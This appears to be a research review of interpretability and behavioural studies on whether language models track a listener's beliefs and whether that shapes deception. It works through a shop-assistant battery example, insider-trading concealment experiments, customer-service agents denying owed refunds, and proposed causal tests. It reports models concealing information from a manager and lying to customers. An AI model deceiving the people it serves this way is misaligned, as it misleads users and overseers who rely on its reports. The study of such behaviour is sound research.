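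Wimmer and Perner devised the false-belief task to find out when children become able to track other people's mental states, an ability psychologists call "theory of mind". In a well-known version, Maxi leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard, and someone moves it to a green cupboard while he is out. The experimenter asks the child where Maxi will look for it. A child who says "green" is going by where the chocolate is. To say "blue", the child has to separate Maxi's belief from their own knowledge, which children start to do at around four to six years old.

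In the shop example, the six hours on the product sheet correspond to the green cupboard, and the ten hours the buyer believes correspond to the blue one. Large models do well on written versions of the task. Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-4 matched adults on published false-belief tests, although its training data probably included many of them. Michal Kosinski avoided this problem by having an assistant write forty new tests, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. But a model could also pass by using regularities in how such stories are written, so several teams have looked for representations of the beliefs in models' activations.

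### Two points of view in one model

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) studied the language models Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B using short stories from the BigToM collection. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers added a statement about the milk after each version and labelled it both from Noor's point of view and from that of a reader who knows everything.

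| Version of the story | Statement | True for the reader? | True for Noor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No |
| Noor misses the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | No |
| Noor misses the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | Yes |

The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each attention head, using its activations at the last token. In Mistral, the best probe for the reader's view was 97.8% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. For the main character's view, the probes for most heads did no better than chance, but those for a group of heads in the middle layers did better, and the best reached 78.3%. These figures are averages over 100 random splits of the data. They also trained probes to predict both labels at once. The best of these predicted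 the correct combination out of four 79.0% of the time, where guessing gives 25%.

How much the 78.3% shows depends on what else the head might encode. The best head scored 80.7% on stories where Noor sees the swap and 76.2% on stories where she misses it. If it encoded only the reader's view, a probe would do well on the first kind and badly on the second. It is harder to rule out that the head encodes two separate facts, whether the statement is true and whether Noor saw the swap, without combining them into what Noor believes. A linear probe using those two facts could get at most three of the four rows in the table right, or 75%. Zhu and colleagues tested their best heads against that threshold, and the heads narrowly passed. The 79.0% for the combined labels is weaker evidence on this point, because the two separate facts are enough to identify the row.

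Zhu and colleagues then shifted the activations of the most informative heads along directions taken from the probes while the models answered questions about what the characters believed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the character's belief was true and when it was false, and the percentage of scenarios in which the model got both versions right.

| Direction added | Mistral: true / false / both | DeepSeek: true / false / both |
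|---|---|---|
| None | 95 / 33 / 31 | 73 / 47 / 37 |
| Random | 97 / 33 / 32 | 72 / 49 / 40 |
| Character thinks the statement true | 96 / 30 / 29 | 73 / 50 / 42 |
| Reader thinks the statement false | 84 / 49 / 41 | 65 / 46 / 44 |
| Character thinks it true, reader thinks it false | 85 / 66 / 58 | 63 / 74 / 38 |

The last direction doubled Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs and nearly doubled the share of scenarios it got entirely right. DeepSeek's accuracy on false beliefs also rose a great deal, but the share of scenarios with both answers right barely changed. The intervention seems to have made DeepSeek more likely to answer that a character was mistaken, without making it much better at distinguishing which characters were. A probe along the direction for the character's belief alone could identify what Noor believes, but pushing Mistral's activations along that direction had almost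 no effect on its answers about her.

The effect in Mistral extended to ToMi, a differently written test. The same direction raised accuracy on ToMi's false-belief questions from 63.8% to 71.0%, while a random direction left it at 63.3%. Mistral's score on a test of general knowledge barely changed (57.5% before and 57.7% after), so the intervention had not simply improved or damaged the model as a whole.

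Later work mostly supports these findings but also shows that the representations are fragile. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Matteo Bortoletto and colleagues found that probes read beliefs more reliably in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions. The representation of the all-knowing view was fairly stable, but the representation of other people's beliefs changed with irrelevant details of the prompt.

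In *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) extended the method to models that process video. They made 1,296 short clips, with accompanying text, of two figures moving between three rooms, where a closed door blocks a figure's view. Many attention heads from the middle layers onwards separated what the main figure knew from what the viewer knew, and steering those heads improved the models' answers. A follow-up, *Video-Only ToM* (2026), found that these representations were coherent within each kind of task but differed between tasks. A probe for one kind of belief may therefore miss another.

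### How a model looks up a belief

Probes can show where a belief is readable, but they don't explain how the model arrives at it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked this out in some detail for Llama-3-70B, a Meta model with 80 layers. Suppose that Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither can see what the other is doing. The researchers ask what Carla believes the cup contains. The model answers in four steps:

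1. It numbers the characters and objects. In layers 20 to 34, the activations at each name and object encode whether it came first or second in the story, so Carla and the cup are both "second".
2. It files the numbers with the drinks. By layers 33 to 38, the activations at the word "coffee" contain Carla's number and the cup's number, together with the coffee's own position as the second drink.
3. It looks up the position. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, copies of their numbers move to the final token. Attention heads match them with the numbers filed at "coffee" and bring back "second drink".
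4. It looks up the word. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses this position to fetch "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 "lookbacks". In each, the model stores a label next to some information and later uses a copy of the label to find that information.

To test this account, they ran the model on a second story with new drinks and the characters in the opposite order. The right answer there was "tea", the first drink mentioned. They then copied the activations at the final token from the second story into the first. If those activations already contained the answer, the model should have said "tea". When the copied activations came from layers 34 to 52, the model said "beer", which was the first drink in the original story but the right answer in neither, so the activations in those layers must encode a position in the story. When the copied activations came from after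 layer 56, the model said "tea" in all 80 cases.

If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla, the model uses a third lookback. The model marks the sentence about who can see whom, and later tokens use that mark to retrieve information about Carla and add it to what Bob knows. Replacing this sentence's activations in layers 10 to 23 changed the answer about Bob from "unknown" to the name of the drink. The researchers are less sure exactly what information the model retrieves in this step.

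Prakash and colleagues found similar mechanisms in two other models, including one with 405 billion parameters. In these stories, a character either knows what a container holds or doesn't, so nobody is mistaken. They also found the mechanism in BigToM stories, which do include mistakes. But the lookbacks that find "coffee" are a general way of keeping track of a text, and would work just as well for a question about who owns which cup. Only the step about who can see whom is specific to what people know.

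### Where the model separates belief from fact

When a buyer is wrong about a battery, the model has to handle a belief and a fact that conflict. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models pairs of sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." Every story contained two colours, and the sentence order was randomised, so models could not succeed by copying the only colour or repeating the last one. On a related test in which characters see only some events, models with 3 billion parameters were unreliable, while those with 7 billion did well.

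The researchers looked for a small part of the activations that controls the colour in the answer. They found one, which they call a value slot, but it didn't distinguish Anna's belief from reality. An intervention they trained to change the model's answer about Anna's belief was almost as effective at changing the answer about the actual cup (87% to 95% of its full effect, depending on the model).

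The separation happens at the end of the question, in what the researchers call a router. They took the router's activations from another story, in which someone had a belief about a different object of a different colour, and copied them into the prompt "The cup is". The model usually completed this prompt with the true colour, red, but after the change it completed it every time with "blue", the colour Anna believed it was, rather than the colour from the other story. Removing the router for beliefs from OLMo-2-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, reduced its accuracy on questions about beliefs from 96% to zero.

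The model stored the colour in the same slot whether the story stated Anna's belief or the model had to infer it from what she had seen. Changing which event Anna saw changed the inferred belief in about 99% of cases. This is encouraging for the shop case, because buyers seldom say things like "I believe that the battery lasts ten hours".

But these results also complicate the second part of the three-part pattern. A probe that finds "ten hours" in the activations may have found only a value, with no sign that the model treats it as the buyer's belief. Steele and colleagues conclude that the model re-reads a value from the text when a question requires it, rather than keeping it in a dedicated store. Their experiments asked the model what Anna thought, but nobody asks the shop assistant what the buyer thinks, so it may never work that out.

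An accurate probe wouldn't necessarily show that a model represents what the listener believes. In one model, a linear probe on the colour words identified with perfect accuracy whether a colour came from the sentence about belief or the one about reality, but the value slot at those words played no part in choosing between them.

### From characters to the person in the conversation

A story states who saw what, but in a conversation the model has to infer who the user is and what they think from their messages. Researchers first studied stable characteristics. The probes in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat, an older Meta model, with accuracies between 94% and 98%. The researchers added a sentence beginning "I think the age of this user is" to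 the conversation and read the activations at its end. The added sentence makes the characteristic easier to read, but it may itself have prompted the model to infer it.

A more basic problem with these scores is that a classifier can match them without access to the model. Garg (2026) trained such a classifier in *How High Is 0.6?*, using only counts of words and short phrases in the conversations. It scored 92% to 98%, and all the published scores fell within its margin of error. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal the user's characteristics, so the words alone were mostly enough to identify them.

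Garg proposes measuring how much a probe adds to what the text already reveals:

U = (probe's score − score from the text) / (best possible score − score from the text).

If a text classifier already scores 0.95, even a perfect probe can add only 0.05. Truth probes score much higher on this measure. Garg trained a text classifier on comparisons of numbers and tested it on Spanish–English translations, where its accuracy was 0.49, about chance. The published truth probes reached 0.97, so U is (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or about 0.94. Garg thinks the scores for users' characteristics neither establish nor rule out that the model represents those characteristics. So for now, the evidence that models represent the truth is stronger than the evidence from the probes for users' characteristics that they represent their users.

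Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, used real conversations and a different method. They first gave a model a conversation and asked it multiple-choice questions about the user, such as whether the user was trusting or sceptical of AI. Its answers served as the labels, because the aim was to find what the model takes the user to be like, which may be wrong. They then took the activations h at the last token of the conversation, before any such question, and compressed them into 128 numbers:

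v = A · h.

A second copy of the model received the questions but not the conversation. The researchers added the compressed description to its activations,

h′ = h₂ + B · v,

where h₂ stands for the second copy's own activations. They adjusted A and B until it gave the same answers as the first copy. Since it had never seen the conversation, whatever it knew about the user must have come through v.

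They did this for 13 characteristics in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, editing v to describe a different kind of user changed the model's answers about that characteristic in 78% of trials. An equally large edit to the raw activations changed them in 21% of trials, and a random one in 13%. Answers about the other characteristics also changed, in 37% of trials on average, so the method was only partly selective. The edits affected ordinary replies too. For example, changing the user's apparent income from middle to low made the model recommend cheaper travel, and changing the user's apparent intentions affected how often it refused harmful requests.

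These interventions are good evidence that a model's representation of its user can affect what it says. In the same study, probes trained on messages that announced the user's characteristics scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar messages, on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on such conversations. A probe for a buyer's belief that was trained on statements like "I believe it lasts ten hours" might likewise fail on "It lasts ten hours, right?"

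None of the 13 characteristics is a belief about a particular fact. The closest ones that Holmov and colleagues include are whether the user trusts AI and whether the user is looking for the truth or for confirmation. A dishonest salesman would find both useful, but neither is a belief about the ten hours.

To look for the mistaken belief itself, one could adapt Noor's story to the shop. Suppose the manufacturer has corrected the battery life from ten hours to six, and two buyers say that they read the old sheet and that a correction went out by email. One says the email arrived, and the other says it never did. The conversations use nearly the same words, so a classifier that counts words would struggle to tell them apart. If a probe could still tell which buyer was mistaken, and if editing that representation changed whether the model volunteered the correction, that would be good evidence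 that the model represents what its listener believes.

### Is it a theory of mind?

In 2023, the psychologist Tomer Ullman argued that success on false-belief tasks probably does not show a theory of mind. He altered the tasks slightly, in ways that should have changed the answer. In a standard task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes that it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 often still answered as if the person were mistaken. This suggests that the model was recognising a familiar kind of story.

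One reply is that the models may misunderstand the physical situation rather than anyone's beliefs. Keller and Eisenmann report that Pi and colleagues traced many of these errors to gaps in the models' knowledge of the physical world, and that many disappeared when they spelled out what a transparent bag implies about what people can see. A second reply is that models have improved. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) argues that models trained to reason in writing before answering cope better with altered tasks. Some evidence also comes from inside models, where Steele and colleagues' router for beliefs still worked when "believes" was replaced with "reckons" or "is convinced". These replies weaken Ullman's objection as a claim about language models in general. However, Bortoletto's results suggest that the representations themselves can be sensitive to wording,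 so a probe that works on one prompt needs testing on others.

Another objection is that predicting a belief differs from using that prediction. Zhu and colleagues list results for several models from 2023 on two kinds of BigToM question, one about what a mistaken character believes and one about what that character will do next. GPT-4 was right 98% of the time about beliefs and 81% about actions. The scores were 75% and 36% for Claude 2, and 69% and 19% for GPT-3.5. Newer models may do much better, but the gap shows that a model can correctly identify what someone believes and still fail to use that belief to predict what they will do.

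A fairer test of acting on a belief is a game in which the model has something to gain. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models play an employee who decides in each round whether to work or shirk, while a computer program playing the employer decides whether to inspect. The program adapts to the employee's choices, so the employee does better by anticipating it. Asking GPT-4.1 to predict the employer's move before choosing raised its average payoff from 18.5 to 27.8, about the same as people achieved. At first sight, this suggests that GPT-4.1 could already model its opponent and only needed a reminder to do so.

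But the same prompt also raised DeepSeek's payoff from 18.0 to 25.1 and Gemini's from 14.2 to 22.4, although DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse than chance. So better predictions can't explain all the gains. Groups that changed their move more often tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped partly by making the models less predictable. The best evidence that a model acted on beliefs about its opponent comes from GPT-5, which wasn't asked to make predictions. Sohail and colleagues found that in a version of rock-paper-scissors, it adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned to its opponent's sophistication and outperformed the human players.

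Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that models may use what they represent about beliefs only when a situation looks like a theory-of-mind problem. Whether this counts as having a theory of mind is partly a dispute about words, and psychologists still disagree about how people reason about other minds. The three-part pattern requires less, because the model only has to represent one belief of one listener at the time it answers. But a buyer's casual question about a battery does not look like a puzzle about Maxi's chocolate, so the model may not use what it represents about the buyer's belief. As with the battery life, asking the model what the buyer believes might prompt it to work that out for the first time.

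Van Duijn and colleagues describe a useful experiment, in which researchers would change a model's representation of another player's belief in the middle of a game such as Hanabi. In this cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own. To play well, they must keep track of what the others know, but nobody asks them about it. Van Duijn and colleagues knew of no one who had done this experiment.

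## Does the listener's belief affect whether the model deceives?

Even if researchers found clear signals in the shop assistant for both the six hours on the product sheet and the buyer's belief that it was ten, the false "Yes" could still come from a habit of agreeing. The signal for the buyer's belief is evidence of an attempt to mislead only if it helped produce the answer.

Models sometimes don't use information they have about the other party. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), language models bargained as buyers and sellers, and in some runs one side had extra information about the other's priorities. The agents could model those priorities but did not use them to get better deals. Giving only the seller this information raised the buyer's payoff by about 0.07, and the sellers often made concessions without getting anything in return.

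Testing this requires keeping the facts the same while changing what the listener believes. Shkolnikov did this in September 2026 with two models that anyone can download, Google's Gemma 4 26B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B. He designed his experiments around four "misattributions", his term for mistakes people make when interpreting a model's false answers.

### Four ways to misread a false answer

One mistake is to ask a model afterwards what it had in mind and believe the reply. Shkolnikov showed models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When he later asked which one they had chosen, their answers ranged over all ten. The text up to that question was identical in every run, so the model's internal state was identical too and could not have contained a different choice each time. When the prompt itself named a secret choice, the models assigned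 that option a probability of about 99.9%. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for treating a later report as evidence of an earlier choice or reason. If the shop assistant later said it had answered "Yes" to get the sale, this would not establish that the sale had influenced its answer.

Selection misattribution means mistaking a randomly drawn answer for the one the model prefers. Shkolnikov had Gemma and Qwen read a twenty-line equipment log and answer questions such as whether it recorded more than five warnings. Many sampling rules discard very unlikely tokens before drawing one, and the rule used here left the false answer available in only 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one in five sampled answers was false, including some that the model had scored below the true answer. When an external random selector picked the answers instead,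 it returned the false one about 53% of the time, although the models scored the true answer higher in most cases. Researchers therefore need a model's scores for both answers to find out which one it prefers, and most companies' chat services do not show those scores.

A model can also prefer a false answer for reasons other than the advantage it brings. Overlooking this is an error called utility misattribution. Shkolnikov's remedy is to compare two falsehoods. A trader that used an inside tip can protect its gains by denying that it did, but a trader that didn't use one gains nothing by falsely confessing. A model that favours both falsehoods may just be inaccurate, whereas one that favours only the profitable denial may be responding to the benefit of misleading someone.

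Finally, emergence misattribution means crediting the model with a strategy that came from its prompt or its training data. For example, a prompt that describes a ruthless salesman already contains much of the strategy.

### What Amy already knows

The main experiment adapts an insider-trading scenario that researchers have also used to test deception probes. The model, Alpha, has already traded on a merger tip from a colleague, Sally, and its manager, Amy, is about to ask about the trade. In one version, Amy knows nothing about the origin of any trade except what Alpha reports. In the other, she has already received Sally's message and knows that Alpha heard about the merger before it was public. In both versions, the report cannot affect the gains, so concealing the tip earns no money.

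Shkolnikov wrote all the text before the question himself and read the models' scores without sampling an answer. He measured the preference for concealment as

q = P(D) / (P(D) + P(T)),

where P(D) is the probability of the deceptive answer and P(T) that of the truthful one. When Amy did not know about the tip, q was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen than when she did.

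These averages combine very different results. The concealing answer is "No" to the question "Did non-public information reach you before the announcement?" but "Yes" to "Was the merger unknown to you until it was announced publicly?"

| Form of the question | Concealing answer | Increase in Gemma | Increase in Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive ("Did information reach you?") | "No" | 59 points | 25 points |
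| Negative ("Was the merger unknown to you?") | "Yes" | 8 points | 1 point |
| Average | | 33 points | 13 points |

One possible explanation is that the sentence about Amy's ignorance raises concealment by c points and also raises the rate of "No" answers by n points, whatever the question. For Gemma, c + n = 59 and c − n = 8, so c is about 33 and n about 26. For Qwen, c is 13 and n is 12. Nearly half of the increase under positive questions would then be a shift towards "No" unrelated to concealment, and each model's average across the two forms of question would be a fair estimate of the increase in concealment. But the two effects may not simply add together, and Qwen's smaller increase, of one point, is hardly an effect at all. Shkolnikov warns against quoting either average without the form of the question.

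The two versions of the prompt also differ in more than Amy's knowledge. The version in which she knows about the tip repeats the truthful answer by stating that Alpha heard about the merger early. A model could answer truthfully more often in that version because it has just read the answer again, rather than because Amy can no longer be fooled.

A follow-up experiment used more closely matched sentences, in which Amy had no record of the trade's origin, a partial record or a complete one. It also varied whether she would read the report, since an unread report cannot mislead her. The models were also asked how much the report could change Amy's conclusion. The first run failed its checks that the models had understood the situation. In the revised run, the models did not treat the partial record as giving Amy an intermediate level of knowledge. Shkolnikov concludes that the follow-up does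 not show that a change in Amy's belief caused the original effect.

The original result is still the best available evidence that a listener's knowledge can affect a model's preference for a false answer. It comes from two models and one kind of story, and the prompt stated what Amy knew, whereas the shop assistant would have to infer what the buyer knew.

### Payoffs and supplied tactics

If Alpha conceals the tip in order to make money, it should stop when concealment costs money. Shkolnikov tested this with two opposite rules. Alpha forfeited its gains under one rule if its report named the source, and under the other if the report left the source out. But when he asked the models which kind of report would forfeit the gains, their answers were not reliable enough for the experiment to settle whether the payoff mattered. The comparisons that depend on it are therefore exploratory.

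In one of these, the prompt told Alpha that its objective was to maximise quarterly returns. With positive questions, this raised Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 points when concealment protected the gains and by 3 points when it forfeited them. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. A model pursuing returns should have become less inclined to conceal when concealment forfeited the gains. The instruction may have worked by suggesting a type of character, since in stories, traders obsessed with returns often hide things. The models could also have been pursuing returns but misunderstood which report would cost money.

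Another version told the model that Alpha was fictional and that its own performance in the experiment was scored separately. This score moved the preference by about 6 points in Gemma and 11 in Qwen, compared with 1 and 3 points for Alpha's gains. These results suggest that neither objective fully controlled the answer. They don't establish that the models gave more weight to their own score, because the stakes weren't comparable.

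Telling the model how to deceive had a much larger effect. Shkolnikov gave the models an objective (preserving the gains) and a reason to conceal the source, then tested the effect of also telling them to describe the trade to Amy as the result of public analysis. This tactic raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. When the models reasoned in writing first and he cut their reasoning off before it stated an answer, the increases were still 36 and 29 points. He had not preregistered this experiment, and models trained to follow instructions might be expected to follow this one. They may still be able to devise such a tactic themselves, but a false answer from an assistant that has been told how to mislead customers is weak evidence about whether it would have chosen to mislead them.

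### Games and customer service

Other experiments change the listener's situation without examining the model's internals. In Taylor and Bergen's two-player games, the other player normally chose a move after reading the model's message. In one variation, that player had already chosen, so a false message could not affect the outcome. Of the 18 models, 11 misreported their move significantly more often when the message could still affect the other player's choice. In another comparison, 11 models misreported more in a competitive game than in one where nobody could score, although only four of these differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

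In the most deceptive cases, models misreported about half the time. An ideal player would do the same in the competitive game, because a message that is always false is as informative as one that is always true. Varying the order of play is useful because it leaves the scores unchanged. The models may still have reproduced patterns from descriptions of similar games.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), by contrast, seems to show that the listener's trust has little effect on whether a model lies. Eighteen models worked in simulated customer service, where the company would benefit from denying customers something they were owed, such as a refund. The researchers counted a lie only if the model had first identified the correct entitlement in a neutral test. The customer, played by another model, started with low, medium or high trust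 in the agent. Across all 18 models, the agents lied in about 24% to 25% of cases at every level of trust. When explicitly instructed to lie, they did so in about 69% of cases, again at every level.

Customers' trust strongly affected whether the lies worked. Among the 11 models that lied often enough to compare, the success rate without an instruction to lie rose from about 18% with distrustful customers to 58% with trusting ones. The models lied at a constant rate regardless of trust, although a strategic liar might lie more to customers who are easier to fool. This is weak evidence that the models ignore what their listeners think, because the prompt never told them how trusting a customer was and they could only infer it from the conversation. Trust in the agent is also different from a belief about the refund.

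*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) came close to a better test by varying whether buyers and sellers in a negotiation knew the lowest price the seller would accept and the highest price the buyer would pay. A judge model rated how honest the agents were about their own limits, but only in conversations where at least one side did not know both prices. Rating the conversations where both sides knew both prices would have shown whether the agents still misrepresented their limits to someone who already knew them.

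### A small set of attention heads

Models that reason in writing make it possible to ask when a deceptive answer becomes likely. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, took a model's reasoning, cut it off after each of many sentences and had the model finish it 50 times from each point. The share of deceptive endings after sentence k gives an estimate p(k). They call a sentence a commitment to deception if

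p(k) − p(k−1) > 0.3.

The sentence "I'll confirm the ten hours" would qualify if adding it to the shop assistant's reasoning raised the share of continuations that led to a false answer from 20% to 80%. This method avoids deferred commitment because nobody asks the model to explain itself afterwards.

The study tested four models in five situations, including a card game in which players can bluff and a used-car sale in which only the seller knows about the defects. The instructions never told the models to deceive. Depending on the model, between 16% and 58% of the deceptive reasoning texts contained such a jump, usually a little past the middle.

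Merrill and Srivastava then looked for the attention heads responsible, using only the card game. At each jump, they replaced the activations of selected heads with those from an honest continuation of the same text. Replacing 0.8% to 8.3% of a model's heads cut the probability of the deceptive sentence by 45% to 75% in the card game. Replacing the same heads cut it by 31% to 77% in the other four situations. Replacing randomly chosen heads usually had a much smaller effect.

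As in the earlier experiments that copied activations from honest runs, the replacements may have supplied the honest content itself. And a model that becomes less likely to write one deceptive sentence can still write a different one. A second test avoided both problems by adding an average honest direction to the same heads while a model with 7 billion parameters wrote freely. Deceptive endings fell from 63.0% to 51.9%. The intervention lasted only for the first 50 tokens, so the model could have returned to deception later.

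These heads seem to help produce deceptive answers in different situations. It is unknown whether they use the listener's belief, because Merrill and Srivastava neither varied that belief nor looked for it in the activations. They labeled deception by comparing the model's action with the facts. In a maze game, for example, they counted any advice that did not follow a shortest route as deceptive, even if the model had misread the map. One test would be to repeat the intervention with a car buyer who already knows about the defects. If the heads mattered just as much there, they would probably be producing false statements whatever the buyer believed.

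The heads that Pandey studied carry a signal that a statement is wrong. In seven models, the heads that mattered most when the model was under pressure to agree with a user's mistake were largely the same as those that mattered when it was instructed to lie. A researcher therefore cannot tell from their activity whether the assistant was agreeing out of habit or trying to mislead. The listener's belief might distinguish the two, but Pandey did not study it either.

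### The experiment nobody has run

Thormann, whose definition of strategic deception requires a desire about the listener's belief, proposes a way to look for the missing connection. It has three steps:

1. Train a probe to recognise that another agent is about to acquire a true or a false belief, using stories like those in which researchers have already decoded characters' beliefs.
2. Check whether the representation is active at the last token of the model's own deceptive answers.
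3. Disrupt the activations that the probe relies on most, and see whether the model becomes worse at deceiving.

If the listener's belief does affect whether the model deceives, the model was probably using a prediction of how its answer would affect the listener. In the shop example, that prediction would be something like "this buyer will go on believing in ten hours". Thormann thinks there is not yet enough evidence for this causal link, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published the experiment.

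The closest work may be *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), which fine-tuned models to make their activations for prompts about themselves and about others more alike, then measured how often the models deceived. But fine-tuning can change a model in many ways, so a drop in deception would not show that the original model had relied on a prediction about anyone's beliefs.

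Thormann's proposal would need training stories that include listeners who already know the truth and are not fooled. Most false statements in ordinary stories produce false beliefs, so without such listeners a probe could succeed by detecting only that a statement is false. The disruption would also have to come before the first word of the answer. By the last token of "Yes, it lasts ten hours", the model has already given the false answer, and disrupting its activations then cannot change it. A signal that appears only at the end might mean that the model registered the effect of its answer but did not choose the answer for that effect.

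The experiment also needs honest answers for comparison. An honest assistant may predict that "Yes" would mislead the buyer and say "No" for that reason, so disrupting the prediction could make it less honest. In a deceptive assistant, the same disruption should make the false answer less likely. If both kinds of answer became incoherent, the researchers would have damaged the model without learning what the representation did. Even a clear success would show only that a prediction about the buyer guided the answer, not why the model favoured the outcome it predicted.

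### Four buyers

A smaller experiment varies two things and needs no probe for the buyer's belief. Every buyer is planning an eight-hour journey and asks the shop assistant, "It lasts ten hours, right?" The product sheet in the prompt always lists six hours.

One factor is whether the buyer has read the sheet. The customer record includes a line on whether the buyer has opened it, without repeating the figure. This avoids the problem in the trading scenario, which also repeated the truth in the version where Amy knew about the tip.

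The buyers also differ in what the shop hopes to sell them. Half are considering the device, so believing that it lasts ten hours makes them more likely to buy it. The others already own the device and are considering a spare battery. For them, the same mistake hurts the sale, because a device that lasted ten hours would need no spare. The two buyers who have read the sheet are not mistaken, but the assistant's answer would still help or hurt the sale if they believed it.

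| What produces the answer | Has not read the sheet; mistake helps the sale | Has not read the sheet; mistake hurts the sale | Has read the sheet; "ten" would help | Has read the sheet; "ten" would hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (the model misread the sheet) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Habit of agreeing with the buyer's words | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Habit of agreeing with what the buyer believes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
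| Habit of saying whatever favours the sale | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Strategic deception to make the sale | Yes | No | No | No |

A strategic deceiver has a reason to say "Yes" only to the first buyer, because correcting the second would sell a spare battery and the other two would recognise the falsehood. A model that is mistaken about the battery and one that habitually agrees with what the buyer says would give the same four answers, but asking neutrally how long the battery lasts would distinguish them.

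The researchers need to vary both what the buyer has read and what is for sale. If they varied only what the buyer had read, a model that agrees with people's beliefs would look strategic, because it would stop saying "Yes" to buyers who knew the figure. If they varied only what was for sale, a model that says whatever favours the sale would also look strategic.

Real models will not give such clean answers, so researchers would compare the probability of "Yes" in each column. Call these probabilities y₁ to y₄, from left to right, and calculate

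I = (y₁ − y₂) − (y₃ − y₄).

This measures whether the sale affects the model's answer more when the buyer can be fooled. For the idealised answers in the table, I is 1 for strategic deception and 0 for everything else.

A positive I could also arise from two separate tendencies, such as a slight tendency to agree with uninformed buyers and a slight tendency to say whatever helps the sale. Neither might be enough to produce a "Yes" alone, but both together could be. If "Yes" had a probability of 2% with neither tendency, 27% with only one and 88% with both, I would be 0.36, even though neither tendency depended on the other. Researchers can reduce this problem by replacing each y with its log-odds, ln(y / (1 − y)). Independent tendencies add up on that scale, so I is about zero in this example.

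The experiment should also include a question whose false answer is "No", such as "Does it last less than ten hours?", because the trading results depended heavily on the form of the question. Varying the wording of the customer record would help show whether the model responds to the buyer's knowledge or to a particular phrase.

Smith and colleagues point out a more basic problem with such tests. Changing the context can change what a model believes or prompt it to play a role, and either is hard to distinguish from a deliberate attempt to mislead. A note that the buyer has opened the sheet might lead the model to read the sheet more carefully and correct its error, so the researchers would need to check that the model encodes six hours in all four conditions. The mention of a sale might also make the model act like a pushy salesman, and a model that plays this role well would give exactly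 the answers in the last row.

If a model did give those answers, researchers could combine the design with Thormann's experiment. They would change only the model's internal prediction of whether the first buyer, who has not read the sheet, will believe "Yes". If the answer then switched to "No", as it does for the buyer who has read the sheet, the prediction would have helped cause the false "Yes".

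## Can the pattern be found when every statement is true?

In 1966, the film producer Samuel Bronston testified under oath about the assets of his bankrupt company. A lawyer for the creditors asked whether he had any accounts in Swiss banks, and he truthfully said no. The lawyer then asked whether he ever had. Bronston replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." This was true, but Bronston had also once held a personal account in Geneva. A jury convicted him of perjury. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the US Supreme Court unanimously ruled that a literally true answer is not perjury, even if the witness meant it to mislead.

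Listeners usually assume that a speaker is being cooperative, so an answer about the company's account suggests that Bronston had none of his own. Philosophers call this kind of unstated message a conversational implicature.

The Court did not want juries to guess the intention behind an answer that does not address the question, because an honest witness under pressure may have misunderstood it. It thought the lawyer should have asked a follow-up question.

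The shop assistant could mislead a buyer in the same way. If the buyer asks how long the battery lasts, the assistant might say, "Reviewers have reported ten hours." Suppose two reviewers did get ten hours by dimming the screen, but the product sheet lists six hours for ordinary use. A truth probe should classify the assistant's sentence as true. To find the deception, a researcher would have to work out that the buyer will expect ten hours, and then test a sentence that the assistant never produced, such as "It will last you ten hours".

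Shi and colleagues distinguish three mechanisms of deception: fabrication, which is producing false content; omission, which is leaving out relevant truths; and pragmatic distortion, which includes framing true claims in a misleading way. A detector that checks whether a model's statements are false addresses only fabrication. A model can also do all three without any strategy, for example when it writes a one-sided summary or doesn't mention that it is uncertain.

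### Lies and misleading truths in three small models

Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested whether models can mislead with true statements and whether truth probes notice. Berger now publishes as Thormann and also wrote the definition of strategic deception that requires a desire about the listener's belief. The two papers therefore don't provide independent support for each other. (The website of Thormann lists the experiments as joint work with M. Gilles.)

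Berger disputes the assumption that a detector for statements a model knows are false would catch all strategic deception, an assumption the paper attributes to Smith and colleagues. Smith rejected a similar claim in the discussion of his post with Angelou, so he and Berger may disagree less than it seems.

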